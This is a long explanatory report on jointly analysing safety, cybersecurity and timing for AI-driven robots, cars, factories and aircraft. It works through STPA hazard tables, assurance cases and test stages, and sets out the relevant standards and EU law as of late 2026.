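The Safety Graph researchers found the path to a ruptured reactor only when they put the intruder's steps and the plant's safety steps into one model. Most companies analyse the two separately. In a survey reported in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), safety practitioners agreed that they rarely deal with security practitioners when setting requirements or checking a system, and that this hurts their work. Timing is often analysed separately too, by whoever calculates the response times.

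### Four ways in which safety and security interact

Researchers usually sort the relations between safety and security requirements into four kinds. Timing can strengthen, weaken or even change each of them.

| Interaction | Example | What timing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency: one requirement holds only if the other does | A safety monitor protects people only if an intruder can't alter it | The monitor must also finish before its deadline |
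| Mutual reinforcement: a measure for one helps the other | A limit on tracked objects helps in a crowded street and against a flood of false objects | The limit also caps the tracker's running time |
| Antagonism: the two conflict | A driverless taxi must keep strangers out but let passengers out after a crash | Checking that a crash signal is genuine delays the unlocking |
| Independence: neither affects the other | Encrypting stored camera images doesn't change a robot arm's force limit | If both tasks share a processor core, encryption can delay the force control |

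The conflict in the last row is easy to miss. A safety engineer and a security engineer could each inspect the robot arm and correctly report no conflict, because it would appear only in the response-time calculation.

The categories are imprecise. Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues, in *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity*, consider conditional dependency always present, since a lock has to work to keep anyone out and a safety device has to resist hacking. They also find it unclear whether the categories describe requirements, protective measures or something else. In the taxi, the conflict comes from the protective measure, because a simple lock can't meet both requirements but a door that always opens from the inside can.

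*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 ways of modelling safety and security together. Most combined existing diagrams of faults and attacks, and none added a new way to represent the interaction between them. The survey concludes that this interaction is still poorly understood.

### Why fault and attack risks don't simply combine

A manufacturer can run a thousand sensors for a year, count the failures and calculate a rate. A fault tree then combines such figures. If two faults are independent and either one disables a robot's brakes, the probability of losing the brakes is

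P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

With illustrative probabilities of 10% and 20%, the result is 28%. An attack tree has the same shape, but Kolb and colleagues explain that it takes the highest value, because the attacker picks the most promising route. If the two routes succeed 10% and 20% of the time, the result is 20%, though an attacker who can try both without being caught may do better. The 28% is the chance that something goes wrong by itself, while the 20% is the chance that an attempt succeeds, so adding them would give a number with no clear meaning.

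Redundancy causes a bigger discrepancy between safety and security analysis. If each of two lidars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that day is one in a million. But if both contain the same software flaw, an attacker who can disable one can probably disable the other in the same way, so the second lidar adds almost no protection. Safety engineers do allow for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, but attackers deliberately search for them.

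The same applies to fleets. If each of 1,000 robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous fault per day, the fleet has one such fault about every ten days. An intruder with a password that works on every robot could cause a dangerous fault in all 1,000 on the same day.

Attackers can also choose when to cause a failure. Guidance from the University of York mentions that they could trigger a vehicle's emergency brake in the middle of a junction. If a car spends 1% of its driving time in junctions, a random false stop has about a 1% chance of happening in one, but an attacker who can watch the car can make it happen there every time.

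In *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024) calculates the value of this choice in a small example. A system has two components and shuts down if either is lost. A component is lost only if it has a random fault, with 50% probability, and someone also attacks it, at a cost of 10 units.

| What the attacker does | Chance of a shutdown | Highest cost | Average cost |
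|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks one component without knowing about faults | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Attacks both without knowing about faults | 75% | 20 | 20 |
| Looks for a fault first, then attacks a faulty component | 75% | 10 | 7.5 |

An attacker who can see the faults has the same chance of success at half the maximum cost, and spends nothing when there is no fault to exploit. A robot that displays its faults on an open status page gives attackers this advantage. The designer may still want the page because maintenance staff need to see the same faults.

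### Should an attack have a probability?

The argument against assigning probabilities to attacks is that past data is a poor guide to the next one. Stoelinga and colleagues point out that hackers keep changing their targets and strategies, so security decisions often rest on subjective estimates. Some engineers go further and reject the word "probability" for attacks, because it would have to cover events such as a person with a grudge deciding to act in a given week.

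However, a company with a limited budget has to decide what to fix first. Stoelinga and colleagues consider reliable numbers essential for this, partly because people have poor intuitions about risk. They propose a research programme to develop methods that combine data with expert judgement and keep the uncertainty visible.

Much of the disagreement goes away if an analyst separates how often someone will try an attack, which is mostly guesswork, from how often an attempt succeeds under stated conditions, which can be measured. Most of the attack results for signs, patches and false obstacles are success rates under stated conditions. If a sign fools a model in 93% of images, a designer shouldn't rely on the model to resist such a sign, although the figure doesn't show how many cars will meet one.

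Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg avoids attack probabilities in a different way, by giving each fault a probability and each attack step a cost. The method then finds the best trade-offs between probability and cost, without combining safety and security into a single score. The costs need a date, though, because an attack that takes a specialist a month becomes much cheaper once someone publishes a tool for it, while the failure rate of a brake valve stays roughly the same.

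### A warehouse robot, step by step

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an analyst starts with the commands that control a machine and works out when each would be dangerous, without needing probabilities. The method assumes that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when none of them has failed, according to its handbook, as quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). A security extension called STPA-Sec adds attacks to the possible causes.

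A hypothetical robot carries pallets at up to 2 m/s through warehouse aisles where people also walk. A neural network detects people from camera and lidar data, and a planner commands the wheels and brakes. A fleet server sends routes and speed limits over Wi-Fi.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, which here are injury, damage to goods or the robot, and halted deliveries. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to them, such as the robot moving too fast to stop before it reaches a person. *Physical AI* recommends recording who or what each hazard could harm, what triggers it, how severe it could be and which signals would reveal it. For example, the age of the newest image would reveal that the robot's view of the aisle is outdated.

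The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. Commands run from the server to the planner and from the planner to the brakes, and measurements run the other way. The diagram also includes the supervisor who opens and closes aisles to people.

In the third step, the analyst goes through every command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. It may be missing, harmful when given, badly timed, or too long or too short. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that the analyst doesn't yet look for causes or existing protections. Faults and attacks therefore get the same treatment until the fourth step, when the analyst looks for causes of both kinds. For the brake command, the last two steps might produce this table:

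| Unsafe braking | Possible fault | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't brake for a person | A dirty lens hides the person | A printed pattern hides the person from the network |
| It brakes hard under a tall load, which topples | Shiny packaging causes a false lidar echo | Someone spoofs the lidar |
| It brakes correctly but too late | The computer overheats and slows down | An image floods the tracker with false objects |
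| It releases the brakes before it has stopped | A slipping wheel gives a speed of zero | An intruder forges the wheel-speed message |

The third row needs a time limit. The robot brakes at 2 m/s², so it takes 1 m to stop from full speed. If a person steps out 1.6 m ahead and stands still, the robot can travel 0.6 m before full braking must begin, which gives it 300 ms. If full braking begins after 400 ms, the robot hits the person at about 0.9 m/s, even though the brake command was correct.

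Full braking must therefore begin within 300 ms of a person appearing. If the brakes need 100 ms to act, 200 ms remain for everything before them. A small monitor, separate from the network, could enforce this limit by braking whenever the newest result comes from an image more than 200 ms old. It works the same way whether an overheated computer or a latency attack causes the delay. It doesn't help with the first row, where the network produces a result on time but misses the person, so the robot also needs an independent distance sensor that can stop it.

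Each constraint then needs its own analysis. An intruder who gives old images new timestamps defeats the monitor, so the camera must sign each image together with the time it was taken. Checking the signature takes part of the 200 ms. An attacker who can slow the network can now halt the robot whenever they like, which is also a loss, but a smaller one than an injury.

The second row leads to a conflict between two safety constraints. Suppose a tall load stays upright only if the robot brakes at no more than 1 m/s². From 2 m/s, the robot would need 2 m to stop, which is more than the 1.6 m available. Limiting its speed to 1.5 m/s when it carries a tall load lets it stop just within that distance, even with the 300 ms delay.

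Other commands need the same treatment. The server may send the robot into an aisle that the supervisor has just opened to people, even though every component works as designed. An order to slow down may also arrive late because someone is jamming the Wi-Fi. To guard against such delays, designers could let the robot drive fast only while it keeps receiving permission from the server, as with the "continue" messages for an emergency stop.

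### What other methods find, and miss

Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA) starts with a list of components instead of commands. The analyst notes how each one could fail and how an attacker could misuse it, then rates the risks. For the warehouse robot's lidar, the entries might be a scratched window and spoofed pulses. This is a quick way to find a jammed radio or a broken sensor, but the analyst could easily miss the case of the robot in the newly opened aisle, because no component is at fault.

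A company can also run a hazard analysis and a threat analysis in parallel and compare the results. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) favours keeping the safety and security requirements, and their certification, as separate as possible. Security software needs frequent updates, and separation avoids repeating the whole safety approval of a signalling system for each one. As early as 1999, researchers also objected that a merged analysis might examine neither subject thoroughly and could hide the conflicts it was supposed to resolve.

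Feng and colleagues argue the opposite for robots, because separate assessments can miss risks that arise from interactions between software, sensors and actuators. Parallel analyses can work if somebody is responsible for comparing them. In the warehouse, a threat analyst would have to tell the safety team that the image-age monitor relies on a timestamp, and a timing engineer would have to approve the signature check.

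Few studies have compared the methods' results. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied three methods to Revolt, a 3 m scale model of a ship. In one of them, CHASSIS, analysts start by describing how people use a system, then work out how each use could go wrong.

| Method | What it found best | Example from the boat | Main weakness |
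|---|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | Problems in a single component | Jammed wireless link | Can overlook interactions |
| STPA with STPA-Sec | Problems between components or people | A route set while other ships are leaving the dock | Can miss security flaws that cause no unsafe command |
| CHASSIS | Problems in the order of operations | An operator acts before completing the safety procedures, and commands take effect too late | Depends heavily on the experts |

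Drawing the control diagram for STPA alone took 30 hours, slightly more than the 27 hours spent on FMVEA's main table. Torkildson and colleagues noticed that STPA examines one command at a time, whereas a boat avoiding a collision may have to turn and slow down together. They solved this by treating one command as a condition when analysing the other. The warehouse robot's analysis needs the same step, since braking that is safe on a straight path might topple a load in a bend.

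The comparison provides useful examples but can't rank the methods. The same project applied them one after another to a single boat, so what the analysts learned from FMVEA may have helped them with the other two. The boat was also still remotely operated. For systems that learn, Torkildson and colleagues consider none of the three methods sufficient and call for continuous verification.

Other comparisons had similar results. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) cites a study of wireless software updates for cars in which STPA-Sec identified more hazards than CHASSIS, though CHASSIS was better for following information through its life cycle. In Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016), 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft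 collision-avoidance system. STPA covered more software safety requirements than fault trees or a component-by-component analysis, but it took beginners longer. The experiment did not cover security. Finding more hazards is also not necessarily better, because some may be trivial.

STPA with its security extension seems the best starting point for the warehouse robot, because a late command is one of the four cases it always covers. A separate threat analysis should follow to catch flaws such as badly encrypted camera recordings, which endanger people's privacy but never produce a wrong brake command.

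### Joining the results into one argument

After an analysis produces constraints, someone still has to show that the finished machine meets them. An assurance case is a structured argument that it does. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe its three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something like a test result or a proof, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

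A safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe, and a security assurance case argues that it is acceptably secure. In a joint case, the safety claim depends openly on the security claims. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, in *Security-Informed Safety*, put the reason bluntly: a safety-critical system that isn't secure isn't safe. For the warehouse robot, part of a joint case could look like this:

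| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The robot stops before reaching a person who appears 1.6 m ahead | The claims below, plus braking tests on the warehouse floor |
| Full braking begins within 300 ms | Response times measured on the robot's own computer, including under attack |
| The monitor can't mistake an old image for a new one | Attempts to replay images and to disturb the clock |
| An intruder on the Wi-Fi can't alter the monitor | Proof of isolation or a professional attack test |
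| The distance sensor detects people whom the network misses | Trials with different clothing, lighting and positions |

The first claim is only as strong as the weakest evidence it depends on. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) makes this a rule and forbids averaging the evidence. If the robot has excellent detection results but no timing measurements, its developers can't claim that it stops in time. Without this strict rule, a million simulated detections could make up for a missing brake test.

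Learned models make such a case harder to maintain. Lee and colleagues note that outside suppliers may update a model without the system owner's control, so the version in use may not be the one that passed the tests. If the warehouse robot gets a new network, its owner can keep the braking test results but has to repeat the detection trials and also the timing measurements, because the new network may be slower or produce more objects for the tracker.

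Companies may also struggle to find the evidence. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) found that individual teams mostly handled security evidence themselves, without a company-wide system, and that the difficulties were mainly organisational. In the robot's case, the security team might hold a report on clock attacks that the safety team never sees.

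### What each kind of test can show

Developers usually test a machine in stages, replacing simulated parts with real ones. Singh and colleagues set out what becomes testable at each stage and which assumptions remain. Applied to the warehouse robot, the stages look like this:

| Test | What is real | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The decision-making method | Behaviour in thousands of layouts, and under attacks too dangerous to try | Whether real sensors, floors and people behave like the model |
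| Software-in-the-loop | The software the robot will run | Programming errors, blocked queues and messages in the wrong order | Timing on the robot's computer |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The robot's computer, and perhaps its brakes or gripper | Measured response times, and reactions to faults and attacks | Situations missing from the simulated warehouse |
| Supervised field trial | The whole robot and its surroundings | Real lighting, wear and human behaviour | Rare events, and attacks too dangerous to try near people |

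Software-in-the-loop tests usually run on a workstation, so their timing results are a poor guide to timing on the device inside the robot. The workstation has a different processor, better cooling and other programs running at the same time. The vision-language-action models that Jung and colleagues measured were much slower on an onboard computer than on a desktop GPU. Heat makes the difference larger. If a board loses 60% of its throughput when it warms up, a detector that needs 80 ms on a cold board needs 200 ms on a hot one, which uses up the warehouse robot's whole time limit between image and brake command.

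A simulator can also distort timing by pausing or delivering events in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues therefore require the simulator in a hardware-in-the-loop test to follow an agreed clock. In their example, a warehouse robot's real gripper handles a real load inside a guarded area, while the rest of the warehouse is simulated. Testers vary the position of objects and insert delays, and the rig records forces and the time of each command. If the gripper presses too hard, a safety relay stops it.

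The relay has to work without the robot's software. Singh and colleagues warn that a software stop offers no independent protection if it has to wait in the same blocked queue as the commands it should override. They recommend feeding the rig outdated and delayed commands before the robot goes near people, timing the relay's response, and checking that the robot doesn't regain control unnoticed afterwards.

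If the robot brakes in time in all 10,000 independent hardware tests, its true rate of late braking could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that brakes for people 50 times a day would be late about once every two months. This estimate holds only for conditions like those in the tests. An attacker who finds one image that makes the tracker too slow can show it to the robot every time, so the tests also need to include images designed to slow the tracker down.

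## What do standards and laws require of cars, robots, factories and aircraft?

Test results and assurance cases have to satisfy someone outside the development team, usually a regulator, certification body or customer, who judges them against written rules. A standard describes accepted engineering practice, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A law sets goals and penalties but often leaves the engineering to standards. Under EU law, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has recognised for this purpose, can presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

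No sector has one standard for safety, security, AI and timing together. Each combines several documents:

| Sector | Functional safety | Cybersecurity | AI | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | ISO 26262, with ISO 21448 for performance limits | ISO/SAE 21434, UN Regulation 155 | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO 26262: time from a fault to a hazard |
| Industrial robots | ISO 10218:2025 | ISO 10218:2025, where an attack could affect safety | No dedicated standard | ISO 10218: stopping times and distances |
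| Factories | IEC 61508 | IEC 62443 | ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report without requirements | IEC 61508: response time of each safety function |
| Aircraft | DO-178C for software | DO-326A | EASA proposals, ED-324/ARP6983 | DO-178C: worst-case execution time |

In all four sectors, the timing requirements are mainly in the safety documents. The security documents call for authentication, monitoring and encryption, but with one exception they contain little about how long these measures take.

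### Cars

When a car's detector misses a pedestrian, the cause determines which standard applies. If a memory chip failed, ISO 26262 applies, the functional-safety standard for vehicle electronics. If the hardware works but the detector does badly at dusk, ISO 21448 applies, which covers performance limits and foreseeable misuse. ISO 21448 excludes attacks, so a pedestrian hidden by a printed pattern falls mainly under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering. The car behaves the same way in all three cases, and three teams could each assume that another one is handling it.

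ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the two safety standards to learned models and gives guidance on training data and on monitoring a model after sale. It is a "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard and later revises or withdraws.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Engineers also determine how soon after a fault the hazard could occur if nothing intervened. Detection and reaction must fit within that time, which is the same comparison used in the recovery budget for attacks.

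Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate how feasible each attack is, for example by the expertise and equipment it requires, instead of estimating its probability. They also rate how much harm it could do, including to people's safety.

UN Regulation 155 makes much of this legally binding. A manufacturer must first show an approval authority that the whole company manages cybersecurity systematically, from design to the end of a vehicle's life. It must then provide evidence for each vehicle type. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

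### Industrial robots and factories

ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and one for the finished installation around it. Robot makers must provide stopping times and distances, which installers use to decide how far away a light curtain or fence must be. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity, but only where an attack could affect safety. It has no specific requirements for learned models, and it is better suited to robots that stay in place when they lose power than to robots that fall over.

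Many industrial safety standards derive from IEC 61508, which defines four safety integrity levels. Each level allows about a tenth as many dangerous failures as the one below it. The standard requires engineers to specify how quickly each safety function must respond, based on how long the process takes to become dangerous. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at the three higher levels, but it has no method for judging a neural network that detects people. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses how designers could use AI in safety functions.

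IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial cybersecurity. An engineer groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls the connections between them. Unlike the other standards and laws in this section, the series addresses timing. Under its system requirements, access controls must not prevent a safety function from starting, and recording operators' actions must not significantly delay the system's response. For example, an expired key must not block an emergency stop.

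### Aircraft

DO-178C assigns software a level from A to E according to how serious a failure would be. At the strictest levels, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also have to examine worst-case execution times. On a processor with several cores, programs can delay one another through the memory and other hardware they share, as happened on NVIDIA's reserved core. Separate guidance from the American and European regulators requires developers to account for these delays.

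A neural network doesn't fit this method. Millions of parameters together determine whether it recognises another aircraft, so a reviewer can't point to the line of code that implements that requirement. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are therefore writing a guideline for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it covers development and assurance, and as of August 2025 the joint committee aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives target dates of the end of 2026 for a separate report on information security and mid-2027 for one on reinforcement learning.

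The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing binding rules for AI in aviation in two stages. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency published the first proposal in November 2025, with general requirements for AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA's concept paper, updated in June 2026, also covers reinforcement learning and what the agency calls advanced automation.

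Individual approvals don't have to wait for these rules. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites the head of EASA's AI programme, who thought that in early 2026 the agency might certify an AI system that detects nearby air traffic, with continuous safety assessment once it was in service.

DO-326A covers security and links the analysis of attacks to the aircraft's safety assessment, so engineers rate the consequences of an attack on the same scale as those of a failure. Like the car standards, it gives no method for calculating how long a security check takes.

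### EU law in December 2026

Three EU laws affect machines with AI, and none fully applies yet. In July 2026, Regulation 2026/1744 amended the AI Act, postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and moving machinery to a different set of rules.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Adopted, but the older Machinery Directive still governs new machines | 20 January 2027: applies |
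| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026 | 11 December 2027: main obligations apply |
| AI Act, AI in machinery | Direct high-risk requirements removed on 27 July 2026 | 2 August 2028: latest date for equivalent rules under the Machinery Regulation |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in other products, such as lifts | Postponed by a year | 2 August 2028: requirements apply |
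| AI Act, listed high-risk uses, such as safety components in water and power supply | Postponed by 16 months | 2 December 2027: requirements apply |

The amendment's stated reason is that standards and national authorities weren't ready in time. It did not change the Machinery Regulation's start date. In autumn 2026, the Swedish research institute RISE was still preparing companies for January 2027, according to its event page *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*.

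The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), adds security requirements to machine safety law. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against corruption. The machine must also record evidence of any intervention in its software, which many of today's robots could not do.

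Several other requirements are relevant to stopping failures and network attacks. The loss of a wireless connection must not create a hazard, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command to stop. The emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating new risks. A manufacturer can leave it out if it would not reduce the risk, which might matter for a humanoid that falls when it loses power. None of these rules sets a deadline in milliseconds, so the manufacturer has to derive one from its own risk assessment.

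An independent body must assess any safety function that uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". People may dispute whether this wording covers a network that its maker trained once and then froze, since such a network learns nothing new in use. Machines with self-evolving systems must also keep data on safety-related decisions for a year.

The Machinery Regulation excludes cars, aircraft and machines designed specially for military or police use, and leaves household appliances such as robot vacuums to other product laws. The Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of connected products, including robot vacuums, but excludes cars and certified aviation equipment because those sectors have their own security rules. The AI Act applies to cars and aircraft mainly through those sectors' own laws. For example, when the European Commission writes rules for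 AI safety components in aircraft, it has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

### Do machines lose protection until 2028?

Supporters of the July amendment wanted to spare manufacturers duplicate work. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments of an AI safety component under the AI Act and of the complete machine. Instead, the Commission must write the AI Act's main requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

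Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the time until then a two-year limbo. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to detect the driver's colleague, so the emergency brake does not engage. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

The gap exists but is narrower than this suggests. Other products with high-risk AI don't have to meet the AI Act's requirements before August 2028 either, so until then the postponement matters more than the move. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require an independent assessment and a year of records if the forklift's AI counts as self-evolving. But the records are only for the manufacturer to prove compliance to a national authority that asks for them. The regulation doesn't give the driver or the safety representative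 a right to see them, and it doesn't yet have detailed requirements for training data like the AI Act's. If the Commission finishes its rules late, machines will fall behind other products.

### Guidance for AI in critical infrastructure

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is non-binding guidance for operators of power plants, waterworks and similar sites. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical processes. CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the guidance in December 2025.

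The guidance treats timing as a safety problem. It warns that AI may miss the strict deadlines of industrial control, which matters most when the AI takes part in the control itself. It advises operators to test how much delay a new system adds and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI's output falls below a set threshold. This fallback resembles the Simplex architecture, though the guidance doesn't require anyone to prove that the backup can take over in time.

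CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. They also want to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved. Involving a person works for a maintenance recommendation, which can wait for an engineer, but works badly for a control loop that runs every few milliseconds. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. A person can set limits for a fast loop in advance, but software or hardware has to enforce them.

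The agencies recommend sending data out of the plant for the AI to analyse, so that the AI has no permanent connection back in. This would stop an intruder in the AI system from reaching the controllers directly. They also point out that current AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of industrial plants. Plant operators who follow the guidance therefore still have to build much of the safety argument themselves.

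### The United States and China

American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, without approval from an authority before sale. The regulator can order a recall afterwards. The United States has no federal equivalent of UN Regulation 155, although the regulator publishes voluntary cybersecurity guidance.

The main binding American rule on connected cars restricts suppliers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned certain communication and automated-driving software linked to China or Russia from model year 2027, and communication hardware from model year 2030. The bans address the risk that a supplier might include a hidden way to spy on or control cars. They don't cover whether an approved supplier's software is secure or meets its timing deadlines. Software from before 17 March 2026 can stay in use, but only if companies with the prohibited links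 no longer maintain or change it. A car maker that relied on such a company for security patches therefore has to find someone else who understands the code.

China's mandatory national standards for vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496) have applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. They cover largely the same topics as the UN regulations. Car makers must also register their software updates with the industry ministry and get its approval for updates that affect automated driving in which the car, rather than the driver, monitors the road.

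### Where safety and security teams have to work together

Most of the standards now require some exchange between safety and cybersecurity teams, but few specify what it should produce. ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434, for example, both require companies to maintain communication between the two. A company could meet this requirement by holding a monthly meeting, even if nobody there compares the response-time calculations.

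IEC 61508 goes a little further by recommending a security threat analysis if the hazard analysis shows that a malicious act is reasonably foreseeable. IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries, requires a security risk assessment of the safety system, the kind of system that intruders attacked at the Saudi petrochemical plant. In aviation, DO-326A requires a more useful exchange between safety and security work, in which engineers judge each attack by the consequences identified in the safety assessment.

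From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires foreseeable attacks that lead to a hazard to be addressed as part of safety. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements is also deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them.

Manufacturers still have to choose the method of joint analysis and settle the conflicts. For the warehouse robot, no standard specifies whether a signature check may use 20 of the 200 ms available before braking, so the manufacturer has to make somebody responsible for that time budget.

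### Fast patches against slow approvals

A known security flaw becomes more dangerous with time, because more attackers learn how to use it. But safety approval discourages changing the software to fix the flaw, because the approval applies to a particular version that has been analysed and tested. Any change to that version can make the safety evidence out of date.

Even a small patch can do this. In the worked example with two tasks on one processor core, adding a 0.6 ms message check made the perception task miss its deadline. The patch closes the security hole and every message still gets the right answer, so a functional test would pass.

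Retraining a model is harder to assess. It can give the tracker more objects to process or make the network miss people it used to detect, even though the program code has not changed.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report quickly when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, a duty announced in the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* gives the limits as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available.

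These deadlines apply to reports, and the Act sets no fixed number of days for the patch. A mitigating measure can be quicker than new firmware, such as switching off a wireless feature, so a robot maker can protect owners while it repeats the timing analysis. According to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*, flaws that researchers find in good faith don't have to be reported unless an attacker exploits them. A discovery like UniBLEed therefore wouldn't trigger the reporting deadlines by itself.

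From December 2027, the Act will require manufacturers to provide security updates throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years. This should help with robots, where only half of the recorded flaws have a confirmed fix. The Act also requires manufacturers to separate security updates from new features where that is technically feasible. This makes the safety check much easier, because engineers only have to assess the effects of the patch. Automatic installation is the default for many consumer products, but the Act's introductory text exempts industrial settings where an update could interrupt operations.

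### How each sector approves a change

**Factories.** IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis for every change to safety software, then a return to the stage of development that the change affects. Under guidance in the IEC 62443 series, the supplier tests a patch with its product, and the plant owner tests it again before installing it. The patch may have to wait for a planned shutdown. In the meantime, the owner can isolate the vulnerable device or block the service an attacker would use. If security and safety software are separate, as Braband recommended for railways, the owner can patch a firewall straight away.

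**Industrial robots and other machines.** The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require certain additional protection, such as a new protective device that involves changing the safety control system. A security update that the manufacturer planned for therefore doesn't count, although the manufacturer remains responsible for its effects. Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties.

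Suppose a warehouse owner retrains a robot's network and the robot then takes 50 ms longer to react. The risk has increased, but under this definition the change doesn't legally count as substantial if nobody concludes that the robot needs additional protection. The machine must keep a record of new safety software for five years after each upload, which would at least help an investigator find out which version was running.

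**Aircraft.** Developers identify which requirements, code and tests a change affects, and repeat the verification for those parts, including the timing. EASA lets design companies with the right approval release minor changes themselves, but it must approve major ones. Aircraft makers also partition their systems so that they can patch the cabin entertainment system without having the flight controls approved again. Partitioning wouldn't help in the same way with a retrained perception model on the flight-control computer.

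**Cars.** UN Regulation 156, the companion to Regulation 155, governs software updates. An authority first checks the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. Once certified, the manufacturer decides for each update whether the authority has to see it before release.

### Patching a car's brake messages

Suppose security researchers discover that an intruder on a car's internal network can forge brake messages, and the maker develops a patch that adds an authentication check. Under Regulation 156, it would go through these steps:

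1. The maker records the new software version, the vehicles that will receive it and the other systems that depend on it.
2. Engineers determine whether the patch changes anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. Braking is covered, so they have to show that the car still brakes as the approval requires.
3. They also examine whether the patch affects the car's safety in other ways, or changes functions the car had when it was registered.
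4. If the approved characteristics change, the maker applies to the authority for an extension or a new approval and waits for the answer. If they don't, it documents the reasons and can release the patch.
5. The car verifies that the update is genuine and has enough power to complete it. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or a safe state.

The regulation doesn't require a response-time calculation, so the second and third steps guard against a missed deadline only if the maker includes one. With the 0.6 ms check, the calculation would show the perception task finishing 0.2 ms late. The engineers might shorten the check to 0.5 ms, which just meets the deadline, or move it to another processor core and repeat the analysis for that core. If braking performance then stays within the approved values, the maker can release the patch without a new approval.

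The manufacturer mostly makes the decision in step 4 itself, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that nothing relevant has changed. The authority can examine the records and the process later, but by then the software may be running in a million cars. The American system relies even more on checking afterwards. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's driver monitoring, and delivered the change in an over-the-air software update.

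If the maker replaced the pedestrian detector instead, the same five steps would apply, but step 3 would take far longer. An engineer can list the functions that call a new authentication check, but finding out which pedestrians a new network misses means repeating the detection trials as well as the timing measurements.
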